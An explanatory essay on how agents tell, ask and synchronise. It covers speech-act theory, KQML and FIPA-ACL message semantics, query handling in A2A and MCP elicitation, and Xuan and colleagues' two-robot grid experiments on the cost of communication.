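# Telling, Asking and Synchronising: Requests for Information in Agent Communication

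## Informing, asking and synchronising between agents

Agent communication is the study of how autonomous systems exchange messages to act well together. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) repeats the usual definition of an agent as an autonomous entity that perceives its environment and acts to reach its goals. Examples include a delivery robot, a program that plays one side of a game, and a large language model with a task and some tools. When several agents work on the same job, each usually knows something the others don't, and they use messages to share that knowledge.

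Suppose robot A is carrying a load to the packing station in a warehouse. It can go down aisle 7 or take a slower route around it. A fallen pallet may be blocking the aisle. A cannot see into the aisle, but robot B could when it drove past a minute ago. B may send "aisle 7 is blocked" without being asked, which is a *tell*. A may send "is aisle 7 blocked?" and wait, which is a *query*. B's answer is then a *reply*, a tell whose content depends on the question. The two may also *synchronise* by giving each other all their local information. A then learns about the aisle, B learns where A is and where it is going, and each knows that the other has both sets of information. Xuan, Lesser and Zilberstein (2000), in *Communication in Multi-agent Markov Decision Processes*, distinguished tell, query and sync in a planning model of two agents.

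The main difference between telling and asking is who decides to communicate: the agent that has the information decides to tell, and the agent that lacks it decides to ask. A can tell B that it is heading for aisle 7 even if B has no idea that it is, but A will not ask about an aisle it has no reason to doubt. Most of the communication that agents have so far learned by training is telling. Whether their protocols should also support requests for information depends on what counts as such a request, what resources a message uses, and what "support" means.

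### Speech acts

Philosophers of language studied the difference between telling and asking well before it mattered for robots. Austin (1962), in *How to Do Things with Words*, attacked the assumption that statements only ever describe something, truly or falsely. In the right circumstances, someone who smashes a bottle against a hull and says "I name this ship the *Queen Elizabeth*" names the ship by saying so. Likewise, saying "I bet you sixpence" makes a bet, provided somebody takes it. Austin called such sentences performatives and began by contrasting them with plain statements. Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, takes the book's main theme to be that this contrast breaks down, because stating that it is raining is as much an act as promising or betting. If telling is an act, an agent can choose whether and when to do it, and can waste effort on it.

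A speech act has a content and a force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* illustrates the distinction with three sentences about a door. In the warehouse, "Aisle 7 is clear", "Is aisle 7 clear?" and "Clear aisle 7!" share the content that aisle 7 is clear but differ in force. The speaker asserts this content in the first sentence, asks whether it is true in the second and orders someone to make it true in the third.

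Searle sorted speech acts into five classes, mainly by their point, meaning what the act is an attempt to do. Promises, expressions of feeling such as thanks and apologies, and declarations such as "you're fired" make up three of them and matter little here. The other two matter a good deal:

- *Assertives*, which Searle at first called representatives, commit the speaker to something's being the case. The simplest test, though not a perfect one, is whether one can call the utterance true or false.
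- *Directives* are attempts to get the hearer to do something, from a mild suggestion to an order.

Searle illustrated the contrast with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man walks round a supermarket with a shopping list while a detective follows and writes down everything he takes. At the checkout the two lists are identical, but a mistake means something different in each. If the detective has written "bacon" and the man bought pork chops, the detective can correct the list. The shopper who comes home with pork chops can't fix the mistake by crossing out "bacon". An assertive has to match the world, as the detective's list does, while a directive is like the shopping list in that the world has to come to match it.

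On Searle's account, questions are directives, because the asker is trying to get the hearer to answer. *Expanding Searle's analysis of interrogative speech acts* (Nielsen, 2020) traces the idea to Searle's earlier work, which treats questions as a special case of requests and separates real questions, where the asker lacks the information, from exam questions, where the asker already has it. A query between agents is a real question in this sense. The classification is open to dispute. As the Stanford entry notes, asking who is at the door does not obviously fit either the detective's list or the shopper's, and some philosophers avoid this problem by reading the question as the imperative "Tell me who is at the door!"

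For agents, it is more useful to look at what would satisfy the request. "Clear aisle 7!" is satisfied when the pallet is gone, while "Is aisle 7 clear?" is satisfied by a true answer, whether "yes" or "no". The first is a request for action and the second a request for information, and only the second is a query. Grammatical form does not reliably show which kind a request is. "Can you pass the salt?" is phrased as a question but is normally a request for action, while "tell me whether the aisle is clear" is phrased as an order but requests information. A plain statement can also function as a query. If A sends "I don't know whether aisle 7 is clear", a helpful B will answer.

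A high count of directives doesn't show that agents ask each other questions, because directives include requests for action as well as requests for information. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) had language-model agents play 1,100 games of *Among Us*, in which a crew tries to find the impostors hidden among its members, and sorted the agents' talk into Searle's classes of speech act. Nearly all of it counted as directives, but their example of a directive is a proposal to go and check a room together, which is a request for action.

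### Partial observability and the price of a message

Robot A has *partial observability*, meaning it sees only part of the state that its right action depends on. The standard model for a team of such agents is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) lists the model's parts, which in the warehouse are roughly as follows.

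| Part of the model | In the warehouse |
|---|---|
| A set of agents | Robots A and B |
| A set of states, with probabilities for the starting state | Where the robots, loads and fallen pallets are |
| A set of actions for each agent | Drive on, turn, wait, lift |
| Transition probabilities: how likely each next state is, given the present state and everyone's actions | A robot that drives forward usually, but not always, ends up one space further on |
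| One reward function for the whole team | Points for each load delivered, minus the time taken |
| A set of observations for each agent | What a robot's own sensors can pick up |
| Observation probabilities: how likely each observation is, given the actions and the resulting state | A camera sometimes misses a pallet in poor light |
| A horizon (the number of steps), a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, or both | The length of a shift |

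Each agent follows a policy, a rule that determines its next action from its own history of actions and observations. The difficulty arises because the agent can use only its *own* history. If A's sensors show the same thing whether or not a pallet lies in aisle 7, then without communication A's choice of route cannot depend on the pallet. Because the robots share a single reward, neither gains by misleading the other, unlike an impostor in *Among Us*. Any reason for B to stay silent must therefore be something other than a conflict of interest.

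The basic model does not represent messages separately, but they are easy to add. Amato explains that one can treat each message as an extra action for the sender and an extra observation for the receiver, and subtract a penalty for it from the team's reward. The penalty can represent bandwidth, battery use, delay, or the time a language model takes to process the message.

If sending messages carries no penalty and they arrive instantly and without errors, then, as Amato notes, it is optimal for every agent to share its observations with all the others at every step. The team can then act like a single decision-maker that sees everything any member sees. No query can improve on that, because B has already sent whatever A might ask for. In theory, then, such a system has no use for questions, although in practice training may not find the ideal policy, and sharing everything soon becomes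 unmanageable. Experiments that assume these conditions are poorly suited to showing the benefit of questions. Yet according to Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, most existing methods assume instant, reliable communication with unlimited bandwidth, conditions that real deployments rarely meet.

When communication takes time, an agent needs to know how much time a query can save. Suppose aisle 7 saves A ten seconds over the detour if it is clear, but loses it thirty if it is blocked, since A then has to back out. The chance of a blockage is *p* = 0.2. With no message, A does best to risk the aisle, which saves 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 seconds on average. If A can find out first, it enters only when the way is clear and saves an average of 0.8 × 10 = 8 seconds. The query is therefore worth 6 seconds, before subtracting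 the time communication takes. For any *p*, the value is the smaller of 30*p* and 10(1 − *p*). It is greatest, at 7.5 seconds, when *p* is 0.25 and the two routes look equally good to A. When *p* is 0.01, it drops to 0.3 seconds, and A might as well enter without asking. Asking is worthwhile for an uncertain agent only if the answer has a fair chance of changing what it does and the change would bring a large enough benefit.

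With the same numbers, telling takes fewer messages than asking in a small problem. A query and its reply take two messages, but if B knows where A is going, it can tell A about the aisle in one. B can also send a message only when the aisle is blocked and let silence mean "clear". This takes 0.2 messages on average and gives A the same information, as long as A knows that B has looked. Now suppose there are forty such aisles and B can't predict which one A will use. If each blocked aisle takes its own message, B has to send eight on average to be sure of covering A's route, while the query and reply still take two. Asking becomes worthwhile when the informed agent has much to tell and can't guess which part matters.

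### Designed and learned protocols

A protocol determines what messages mean, when agents send them and to whom. In a designed protocol, people decide all of this in advance. Designed agent languages such as KQML and FIPA-ACL also label each message with the kind of act it is, such as inform or query, and this label is called a performative, after Austin. The receiving program then doesn't have to work out whether "aisle 7 clear" is a report, a question or an order.

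In a learned protocol, at least some of this comes from training. Goldman, Allen and Zilberstein (2006), in *Learning to communicate in a decentralized environment*, observed that work on multi-agent planning generally assumes a common means of communication. They studied agents that lack one, and so may misinterpret each other's messages and fail to coordinate. Experiments on emergent language go furthest in this direction. Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026), in *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages*, describe the usual set-up, in which untrained agents can pass each other symbols with no prescribed meaning and come to agree on useful meanings as they work at a task.

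*The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication*, a survey by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), describes a common training method that lets gradients flow between agents. A gradient shows how to adjust a neural network to improve its results. If A acts on a message from B and the action goes badly, the gradient passes back through the message into B's network, and B's next message in a similar situation is a little more useful. The resulting messages are often strings of numbers that people find hard to interpret, and they tend to suit only the task and teammates used in training.

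Such a system has no symbol reserved for questions, so the agents must develop queries themselves, and a query takes more steps to learn than a tell. For a tell, B must learn to send a signal and A must learn to act on it. For a query, A must learn to signal what it needs, B must learn to vary its answer accordingly, and A must learn to use the answer. Until B responds to the question, asking has no effect, so A gets no reward from which it could learn to ask. This is a reason to expect agents to ask less than would be useful, though only experiments can settle how strong a reason it is. Because the messages carry no labels, these experiments also need a way to recognise questions. The natural test is to alter A's message and see whether B's next message changes to fit.

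Language-model agents already have a human language that includes questions, so they do not need to invent a way to ask. They may lack good judgement about when to ask, whom to ask and what to ask about, but a designer's instructions, further training or both can provide it.

### Three ways to support a request

"Should learned protocols support requests for information?" can therefore mean at least three things.

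A designer can give agents a dedicated query action. The designer specifies that a certain message is a request, and perhaps also that the receiver must answer it, and the agents learn when to use it. The agents then don't have to invent questions, but the designer must decide in advance what a question can be about. In the planning model of Xuan and colleagues, for example, a query always fetches the other agent's current local state.

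Or it can mean providing a channel with enough rounds. If B sends one message and A then has to act, A cannot ask anything, however it was trained. To ask a question, A needs to send at least one message to B and get one back before acting. The hardware may rule this out. Xuan and colleagues point out that an agent that can only communicate by broadcasting can only tell. Even when the channel allows questions, agents may not ask any. Two robots with two rounds may use both for telling.

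The last possibility is to train agents to ask. A designer can reward agents for questions whose answers improved the result, train them on examples of good questions, or penalise each message so that they learn to drop the useless ones. Such training requires a channel on which a question can get an answer, and with a language model that channel may be the only thing missing.

Evidence for one of these does not automatically support the others. A designed agent language shows how a dedicated query action is used, but since people put the action there, it does not indicate that training would produce one. A proof that two rounds of messages can do with a few bits what one round can do only with many is a reason to provide a two-way channel, but agents may or may not learn to use it. If agents that could ask keep telling instead, that is evidence against relying on the channel alone and may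 be a reason to change the training, though questions might still have been useful to them.

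## Asking and telling in designed agent languages, from KQML to MCP

Engineers who design an agent language by hand have to choose its message types, and they have included questions since the early 1990s. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) came out of the ARPA Knowledge Sharing Effort, as Finin, Fritzson and colleagues explain in *KQML as an Agent Communication Language*. This was an American defence research programme on large knowledge bases that different systems could share and reuse. Other programs can make little use of a shared knowledge base unless they can query it.

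### KQML

The design paper *KQML* divides the language into three layers. The content layer holds the actual sentence, in whatever language the two agents share. The message layer holds the speech act, and the communication layer deals with routing. If robot A wants to know about aisle 7, it can send robot B this message:

```
(ask-if
  :sender      A
  :receiver    B
  :language    Prolog
  :ontology    warehouse
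  :reply-with  q1
  :content     "blocked(aisle7)")
```

The performative is `ask-if`. The `:language` field names the logic programming language Prolog, and the `:ontology` field names the vocabulary that fixes what "blocked" and "aisle7" mean. The label `q1` lets A match the reply to the question. B has seen the pallet, so it sends:

```
(tell
  :sender       B
  :receiver     A
  :language     Prolog
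  :ontology     warehouse
  :in-reply-to  q1
  :content      "blocked(aisle7)")
```

The content is the same in both messages, but the performatives let a program distinguish the question from the statement without understanding any Prolog. The `:in-reply-to` field marks B's message as a reply, and without it the message would be an ordinary `tell`.

KQML has several performatives for asking and a few that help an agent find someone to ask. *The KQML Language* and Agent Communications Vault's *KQML*, a summary of the original work, list these among others:

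| Performative | Use |
|---|---|
| `tell` | State that a sentence holds, as far as the sender knows |
| `ask-if` | Ask whether a sentence holds, as far as the receiver knows |
| `ask-one` | Ask for one answer to an open question, such as "which aisle is blocked?" |
| `ask-all` | Ask for every answer to an open question |
| `subscribe` | Ask for a new reply whenever the answer changes |
| `advertise` | Announce which messages the sender is willing to handle |
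| `recruit` | Find a suitable agent for a particular message |

A subscription combines asking and telling, since A chooses the subject but B decides when to send updates. It can take far fewer messages than repeated queries. If A uses aisle 7 twenty times in a shift, a query and a reply before every trip add up to forty messages. If the aisle changes between clear and blocked three times in that shift, a subscription takes five messages, counting the request, the first reply and three updates. B also doesn't have to report on aisles that A doesn't use.

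`advertise` and `recruit` are useful when an agent doesn't know which other agent to ask. This problem doesn't arise in the two-robot example, where A knows to ask B about aisle 7, but it can in a large system. KQML therefore provides for special agents called facilitators, which keep track of who can answer what and put askers in touch with agents that can help.

Designers can add their own performatives, but *The KQML Language* requires them to implement any performative with a reserved name in the standard way. This was hard because the early descriptions were informal, explaining performatives by their effects on an agent's stores of knowledge and goals. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque objected in *Communicative Actions for Artificial Agents* (1995) that such descriptions left the meanings vague. Two teams could both implement `tell` in good faith and still disagree about whether an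 agent may tell something it only suspects.

### FIPA: a question as a request to be informed

The next major agent language, FIPA-ACL, had formal definitions for its messages. It came from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a non-profit association registered in Geneva, with 56 members from 17 countries in January 2000. The language has twenty-two message types (Agent Communications Vault, *FIPA-ACL Specifications*), which FIPA set out in its *Communicative Act Library Specification* (2002). Each definition has two parts. The *feasibility precondition* is what must hold before an agent can properly send the message, and the *rational effect* is what the sender hopes to achieve.

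When agent *i* informs agent *j* that φ, the definition is:

```
<i, inform(j, φ)>
  Feasibility precondition:  B_i φ  ∧  ¬B_i (Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)
  Rational effect:           B_j φ
```

`B_i φ` means that *i* believes φ. `Bif_j φ` means that *j* has a settled belief about φ one way or the other, and `Uif_j φ` means that *j* has no settled belief but thinks one side more likely. So B may inform A that aisle 7 is blocked if B believes that it is, and if B does not think that A already has a belief or a leaning on the matter. The effect B is after is that A comes to believe it. (For a receiver that already leans one way or holds the opposite belief, the library has two other acts, `confirm` and `disconfirm`.)

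The precondition doesn't require the information to be useful to A, so B could properly inform A about all forty aisles in the warehouse, one after another.

FIPA has no equally basic act of asking. The lecture notes *ACL & Protocols* gloss `query-if` as asking another agent whether a given proposition is true, which is what one would expect, but the library builds this act out of others:

```
<i, query-if(j, φ)>  ≡  <i, request(j, <j, inform-if(i, φ)>)>
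```

When A asks B whether aisle 7 is blocked, it requests that B perform an act of informing called `inform-if`. A can't request "inform me that aisle 7 is blocked" because it doesn't know whether that is true. `inform-if` is a macro act, shorthand for a choice between two ordinary informs, one that φ and one that not-φ. B performs it by sending whichever of the two it believes, so it never sends an `inform-if` itself.

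Open questions work the same way. `query-ref` is a request for an `inform-ref`, in which the other agent supplies the thing that fits a description, such as the aisle where the pallet fell. The description can specify the only thing that fits, any one thing that fits, or everything that fits, so `query-ref` covers the uses of both `ask-one` and `ask-all` in KQML.

The definition agrees with Searle's view of questions and has practical advantages. An agent's rules for handling requests also apply to questions. In the FIPA (2000) query protocol, an agent that receives a `query-if` or `query-ref` can reply with an `inform`, refuse, report a failure or say that it did not understand. Agents can also compose acts to say things for which the library has no special act. For instance, A can request that B inform a third robot, C. This request is neither a tell by A nor a query on A's own behalf.

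The conditions for asking and answering are also linked. A may ask only if it has no opinion about φ, so if B takes the question to be sincere, it learns that A has no opinion. That is half of what B needs before it can properly inform A, and B would otherwise have to guess it.

The precondition for asking is oddly strict, however. A must have no settled belief about φ, must not lean either way, and must not already believe that B intends to tell it. The last part is sensible, since there's no point in asking for what is already on its way. But the robot from the earlier calculation puts the chance of a blockage at 0.2, so it leans towards believing the aisle is clear. On a strict reading it may not use `query-if`, even though the answer was worth six seconds to it. FIPA's condition covers what the asker believes but not what is at stake in the decision, so a robot that followed it strictly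 would miss many of the questions most worth asking.

A larger assumption is that the other agent is sincere and cooperative. The rational effect is the sender's reason for sending a message, but it is not guaranteed. A sends a request to get B to inform it, but B may refuse. If B does inform it, A will come to believe the answer only if it trusts B to be honest and to know what it is talking about. It is fair to assume that two robots with one shared reward are honest, but they may still be wrong. B's camera may have missed the pallet, and a language-model agent can make up an answer, which violates the precondition of `inform` without any intent to deceive.

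### Singh's objection and public commitments

The computer scientist Munindar Singh criticised this way of defining messages in *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles* (1998). He argued that it should be possible to test whether an agent complies with a standard, and that nobody can test for a private mental state from outside.

Suppose B informs A that aisle 7 is clear, and A runs into a pallet there. Under FIPA's definition, B broke the rules of the language only if it didn't believe what it sent. If B believed the aisle was clear because of a faulty sensor, the message was proper. A log of every message the two robots exchanged would not show whether B broke the rules. Someone would have to examine B's internals to find its beliefs, but the manufacturer may not allow that, and the beliefs may not exist in any recognisable form. This matters most in an open system, where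 different companies build the agents and want to know whose agent is at fault.

Singh instead proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. When B informs A that the aisle is clear, B becomes committed to A that it is. Anyone who sees the message knows about the commitment, and if the pallet turns out to be there, B has broken it, whatever B believed. Nicoletta Fornara and Marco Colombetti specified such a language in *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language* (2002). In it, a request proposes a commitment for the hearer, who can accept or refuse it. A question is still a request to be informed, as in FIPA, but an observer can now see that A has asked and B has accepted, and can follow whether B answers and whether the answer turns out to be true.

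This approach has its own drawbacks. A robot misled by a bad sensor is in breach even though it reported what it believed, which may be right for settling liability but is harsh as a judgement of the robot's conduct. Someone also has to inspect the aisle to establish whether there was a breach. If A reports that it doesn't know whether aisle 7 is clear, A is publicly committed to that, but an observer still can't check it because it concerns A's own state of mind. An agent also can't work out from commitments alone why a message would be worth sending, whereas FIPA's rational effects were meant to let an agent plan its messages as it plans its other actions.

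Singh's objection is stronger against learned protocols than against the systems he had in mind. A FIPA agent might keep an explicit list of its beliefs, but a trained neural network usually doesn't, so a definition of "query" that depends on what the sender believes is hard to apply to it. The test of altering A's message still works, because it depends only on behaviour.

### Agent2Agent: pausing a task to ask

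Language-model agents led to new protocols, whose designers started from delegated work instead of speech acts. Google released Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 to let one agent hand a task to another that may belong to a different company. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that version 1.0 froze on 12 March 2026 and that the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August. The protocol treats the other agent as opaque. The client sees that agent's published description and the state of the task, but not its tools, memory or plans, so it has to ask for anything else it needs to know.

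The unit of work is the task, and at any time it is in one of a fixed set of states, such as submitted, working, completed or failed. In two of them the task is interrupted, waiting for something from outside. One of these is `TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED`, which Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines as the state in which the agent needs additional user input to proceed. Suppose a warehouse agent asks a haulier's agent to book a lorry. The exchange would run like this:

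1. The warehouse agent sends a message describing the job. The haulier's agent creates a task with its own identifier and starts work.
2. It finds that it needs the weight of the load. It moves the task to the input-required state and attaches a message with the question.
3. The warehouse agent sends a new message that carries the same task identifier and gives the weight.
4. The haulier's agent resumes, books the lorry and returns the booking as the task's output.

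By default, the warehouse agent's original call returns as soon as the task finishes or is interrupted, so the agent doesn't have to keep checking for a question. Instead of answering, it can try to cancel the task. The A2A specification also lets an agent send a message asking for clarification before it creates any task.

This reverses the direction of the robots' query, in which the agent that had to act asked another for a fact about the world. In A2A, the agent that has taken on a job asks the agent that gave it the job exactly what is wanted. A client can also open with a question, and the other agent can answer directly without creating a task, but the protocol treats the question like any other message.

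The definition of the input-required state doesn't restrict what an agent may ask about. Requests for permission have a separate state, `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that a task enters this state when a step exceeds the agent's own authority, for example because the agent lacks a credential or because a destructive action needs a human's approval. If the client is working for another agent, it can pause its own task in the same way, and the request then passes up a chain of paused tasks until it reaches a person. The current draft lets implementers decide how far an approval extends, how long it is valid and how someone can revoke it.

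A2A servers must not reveal the existence of resources that the client has no right to access, and they should return the same error for a task that doesn't exist as for one that is off limits. FIPA's approach to refusals was nearly the opposite, since its `refuse` act includes the reason. The difference makes sense when the asker may be a stranger, because a reply like "You may not see the Acme contract" confirms that the contract exists.

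### Elicitation in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an application built on a language model, called the client, to servers that supply tools and data. Most traffic consists of the client calling a server's tools. Sometimes, partway through a call, a server needs something that only the user can provide. It can request this through a mechanism called elicitation.

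The version of the Model Context Protocol released on 28 July 2026 changed how a server elicits information (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Previously, the server had to hold a connection open from the time it sent a question until the answer came. In *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, the proposal behind the change, Roth, McCaffrey and Zimmerman (2026) explain that a popular server runs as many copies behind a load balancer, a machine that distributes incoming traffic. The answer often reached a different copy from the one that had asked, so the copies needed shared storage to match the answer to the question. The user might also take days or months to answer, or never do so. Use of the older mechanism was very low among remote servers, or blocked altogether, which Roth and colleagues attribute to the complexity of running it.

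Under the new scheme, a server that needs more information ends the call instead of waiting for an answer. In a deliberately contrived example from the proposal, a client asks a tool for the weather in New York. The server returns a result of type `input_required`, containing a question asking for the user's GitHub username and a block of text that records the server's progress. The client obtains the username, then repeats the call under a new number, with the answer and the block of text attached. Any copy of the server can handle the second call, because the client has kept the information the server needs and included it in the message.

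Agents' rare use of questions is thus weak evidence that they had nothing to ask. Here a query was available but took a lot of resources to run, so the designers made it more efficient and kept it in the protocol.

The Model Context Protocol's elicitation rules are much more specific than A2A's about what a server may request and how. They define two modes. In form mode, the server sends a short explanation and a description of the form to be filled in. The form can contain text, numbers, yes-or-no fields and choices from a list, but no nested structures. A server must not use a form to request passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials. For those it must use URL mode, which sends the user to a web page so that the secret never passes through the client or the language model. Forms may request names and email addresses, but the user may decline to provide them.

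The client has duties as well. It must show which server is asking, let the user review and change a form before it goes out, and offer clear ways to refuse. The reply then takes one of three forms:

- *Accept*: the user has agreed, and in form mode the answers come with the reply.
- *Decline*: the user has explicitly refused. The server might offer an alternative.
- *Cancel*: the user has closed the window or otherwise dismissed the question without choosing. The server might ask again later.

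Servers must handle both declining and cancelling, a useful distinction that the older languages didn't draw in this way. An agent will give up too early if it treats every missing answer as a refusal, and it will pester people if it treats every refusal as an oversight.

A server may ask a question only as part of a request that the client made, according to *Elicitation*, the Model Context Protocol's guide for its official Ruby toolkit. The proposal from Roth and colleagues is stricter and allows questions only during certain requests, chiefly those to call a tool, read a resource or fetch a prompt. A request to list the available tools, for example, can't trigger one. Servers also may ask only in modes that the client has declared it supports.

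Elicitation is therefore a query to a person, relayed by the client. MCP, one of the main protocols for language-model agents, also lets a server query the client's language model through a feature called sampling, but the July release deprecated it. Sampling will keep working for at least twelve months, though new software shouldn't adopt it. Elicitation, which MCP supports in detail, remains fully available, and Agent Client Protocol has based its own version on it.

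### Messages without speech-act labels

Neither A2A nor MCP labels messages by speech act the way KQML and FIPA-ACL did. An A2A message has fields for identifiers, the sender's role, the content, optional metadata and references to related tasks. The role is either "user" or "agent", which shows who is speaking but not whether they are telling, asking or ordering. The input-required state comes closest to a performative, but it describes the task rather than the message, and it covers both a question about the weight of a load and a request to send a missing file. Developers could add a speech-act label through the metadata or an extension, but the core protocol doesn't require one.

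MCP labels each message with the name of its operation. The July release also puts that name in a header, so that a gateway can route a call without reading the rest, much as KQML's outer layers allowed. `elicitation/create` is nearly a dedicated query performative, but `tools/call` covers both requests for information, such as a search for otters, and instructions, such as one to delete a database. Elicitation can be used to get permission as well as information. Supabase, a database company, plans to use it to have users confirm the cost of a new project before the tool creates one.

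Language models can do without the labels because they can usually identify a question such as "How heavy is the load?" from its wording. But the labels also made questions easy to count. In a KQML log, they are the messages that begin with `ask`. With A2A, a researcher who wants to know how often agents ask each other for information, or a designer who wants to charge them for each question, has to classify free text first. Mistakes are easy to make, because a message like "Can you pass the salt?" is worded as a question but is usually a request for action.

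## Two robots on a grid: the tell, query and sync model

KQML and FIPA-ACL let an agent ask a question, but they don't specify when a question is worth sending. Xuan and colleagues treated this as a planning problem in which two agents decide at every step whether to communicate, and each communication subtracts from the team's reward.

### The model

The model has two agents, X and Y. Each has a local state, which it observes fully, and a set of actions. An agent's next state depends only on its own current state and action, with some randomness, so neither agent can obstruct the other. The reward, however, depends on both local states and both actions, so X can't tell how good an action is without some idea of Y's state.

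This is a simpler case of the Dec-POMDP, because the two agents' observations put together reveal the whole state. Researchers call such a problem a Dec-MDP. Each stage of it runs as follows:

1. Both agents observe their local states.
2. Each decides whether to communicate. Any communication finishes before either agent acts, and no message gets lost or altered.
3. Each chooses an action, using everything it now knows.
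4. The actions take effect and the next stage begins.

A policy for X therefore consists of two rules. X uses the communication rule at step 2 to decide whether to communicate, and the action rule at step 3 to choose an action. Both rules take as input the whole history of X's states, actions and messages, which at step 3 includes what X has just heard. Silence carries no penalty, and in the simplest version every communication carries the same fixed penalty.

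Xuan and colleagues also assume that both agents know the reward function and reason in exactly the same way. If X and Y both know the full state, each works out the same joint plan and carries out its own part, so neither has to propose a plan or agree to one. Negotiation therefore reduces to sharing information, and the model doesn't need requests for action. If Y should go somewhere, X only has to make sure that Y knows enough to work that out.

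### What each agent knows afterwards

Suppose X is in cell 4 of a grid and Y is in cell 11, and X starts a communication.

| Type | What X knows afterwards | What Y knows afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tell | Its own cell, with only an estimate of Y's | Both cells |
| Query | Both cells | Its own cell, and that X asked |
| Sync | Both cells, and that Y knows them too | Both cells, and that X knows them too |

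X can't use a query to tell Y its own position, but Y still learns a little from being asked, because both agents observe communications, while ordinary actions are private. If the robots' policy is to ask only when they have gone off course, Y can infer from X's question that X is off course, but not where it is.

Only a sync lets both agents forget the past. After a sync, both agents know the present states and each can work out what the other will do, and what happens next depends on those states and actions. After a tell, X still has to estimate Y's position from old messages and the time that has passed.

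After a query, X knows both positions, but it still has to predict Y's next move, and Y will act on its own information about X. If Y last heard from X six stages ago, Y may be heading for a meeting place that made sense then. To predict this, X has to remember what Y last heard and when.

Dropping the history makes policies far smaller. On a 4 by 4 grid with six stages to go, X can end up in as many as five cells at each stage, and it can hear either nothing or one of sixteen positions, so its history can branch up to 5 × 17 = 85 ways. Over six stages, that gives at most about 377 billion histories. Many of these can't occur, but an unrestricted policy has to cover all that can. With sync, X needs only the last state that both agents knew, the time since then and its own current cell, which makes 256 × 6 × 16 = 24,576 combinations.

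Xuan and colleagues remark that an agent restricted to broadcasting can only tell, not ask. This holds only if nothing prompts the other agents to reply. In *Analyzing Myopic Approaches for Multi-Agent Communication*, Becker, Carlin and colleagues (2009) build a sync entirely out of broadcasts. As soon as one agent decides to communicate, every agent sends its local state to all the others.

### Meeting on the grid

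Xuan and colleagues tried the model on two robots in a 4 by 4 grid, with cells numbered row by row from 0 to 15. Robot X starts in the top-left corner and robot Y in the bottom-right. A robot can stay put or try to move one cell in any of four directions. A move works with probability *q*. Otherwise the robot slips into a different neighbouring cell or stays where it is. The robots have to meet in the same cell before a deadline, and the reward shrinks the longer they take. They know the map and each other's starting cell, but they can't see each other after that.

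Even here the best policy was out of computational reach, so Xuan and colleagues compared two rules of thumb.

Under "no news is good news", the robots pick a meeting cell halfway along a shortest path between them and head for it. A robot stays silent as long as each move brings it one step closer. When a move doesn't, the robot starts a sync, and the two pick a new meeting cell. For example, if they are heading for cell 3, in the top-right corner, and X slips down into cell 4 instead of moving right into cell 1, they sync and may settle on cell 6.

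Under "silent commitment", the robots choose a meeting cell at the start and never communicate. A robot that slips tries to get back on course by itself.

Syncing did better than silent commitment when communication was free, but its advantage shrank as the message cost rose, and eventually silent commitment did better. This switch happened at a lower message cost when the robots moved more reliably, because robots that seldom slip have little to report. With *q* at 0.96, both policies had expected rewards of about 88, and they differed by at most 1.4 points for any message cost from 0 to 5. With *q* at 0.80, rewards were about 70 and the gap could be several points.

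Syncing helped most when the deadline left a little slack, because the robots could switch to a meeting cell they could still reach in time. The corners are six moves apart, so the robots need at least three stages to meet. With a deadline of three, silent commitment was slightly ahead, because a robot that slipped had already failed and a new plan couldn't help. With a lot of slack, the policies performed similarly, because a robot could recover from a slip without help. In one comparison with a penalty of 5 per communication, silent commitment beat syncing when the deadline was six, but the two were about level when it was five.

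Communication was also less worthwhile when the reward shrank quickly with time, because the fixed penalty for a sync took a larger share of what was left. Xuan and colleagues conclude that agents under time pressure should communicate early if they communicate at all.

The experiment compared sync only with silence, so it can't show whether the robots should have had tell, query or sync. The task also favours telling, because only X can see that X has slipped, and so only X knows when communication is needed. If X told Y its new cell, Y would know both positions, and X could infer Y's position fairly well because Y had not reported a slip. A tell would probably have done nearly as well as a sync. A query would have done badly, because Y can't know when to ask.

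Xuan and Lesser (2001), in *Multi-Agent Policies*, started from a central plan, which specifies what each agent should do in every global state, and worked out how little communication would let two separate agents follow it. Every communication in their method is a sync, so they did not compare the types either. By default, an agent communicates when what it knows leaves it with more than one possible next action. An agent would send a query in this situation, whereas the robots on the grid communicated when they had news.

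Their second rule is to look for ways to remove the same doubt with less communication, which may mean having the other agent start the exchange. Suppose X should do one job if Y's task succeeds and another if it fails, and that Y's task fails one time in ten. X would have to start an exchange every time, but Y could start one only when its task has failed, so the agents would communicate a tenth as often.

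Xuan and Lesser tested the method on a scheduling problem with two agents. Syncing at every state, as the central plan literally requires, took an average of 5.54 exchanges per run. The default rule got the same expected reward, 7.27, with 1.07 exchanges, and the second rule brought this down to just under one. They also tested an ordinary scheduling method in which one agent sends the other a message only if it can't keep a commitment. This method averaged 0.1 messages and a reward of 6.95. That message is a tell, so this is the closest the report comes to comparing a tell with a sync. But the two methods also scheduled the work differently, so the comparison is weak evidence about the messages themselves.

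### Who can see that a message is needed

To see how the types differ, suppose robots A and B work a 1,000-step shift in each of two warehouses.

In the first warehouse, a pallet falls into an aisle ten times during the shift. B sees it each time, and A needs to know at once. If B tells A, they need 10 messages. If A has to ask, it must do so at every step because it can't know when a pallet has fallen. That takes 2,000 messages, including replies.

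In the second warehouse, A receives ten orders during the shift, and it needs to know where B is to hand each one over. B is always moving and doesn't see the orders. If A asks each time, the robots exchange 20 messages (ten questions and ten replies). If B can only tell, it has to send its position at every step to be sure that A has it in time, which takes 1,000 messages.

A sync of two messages takes 20 in either warehouse, because whichever robot sees the need can start it.

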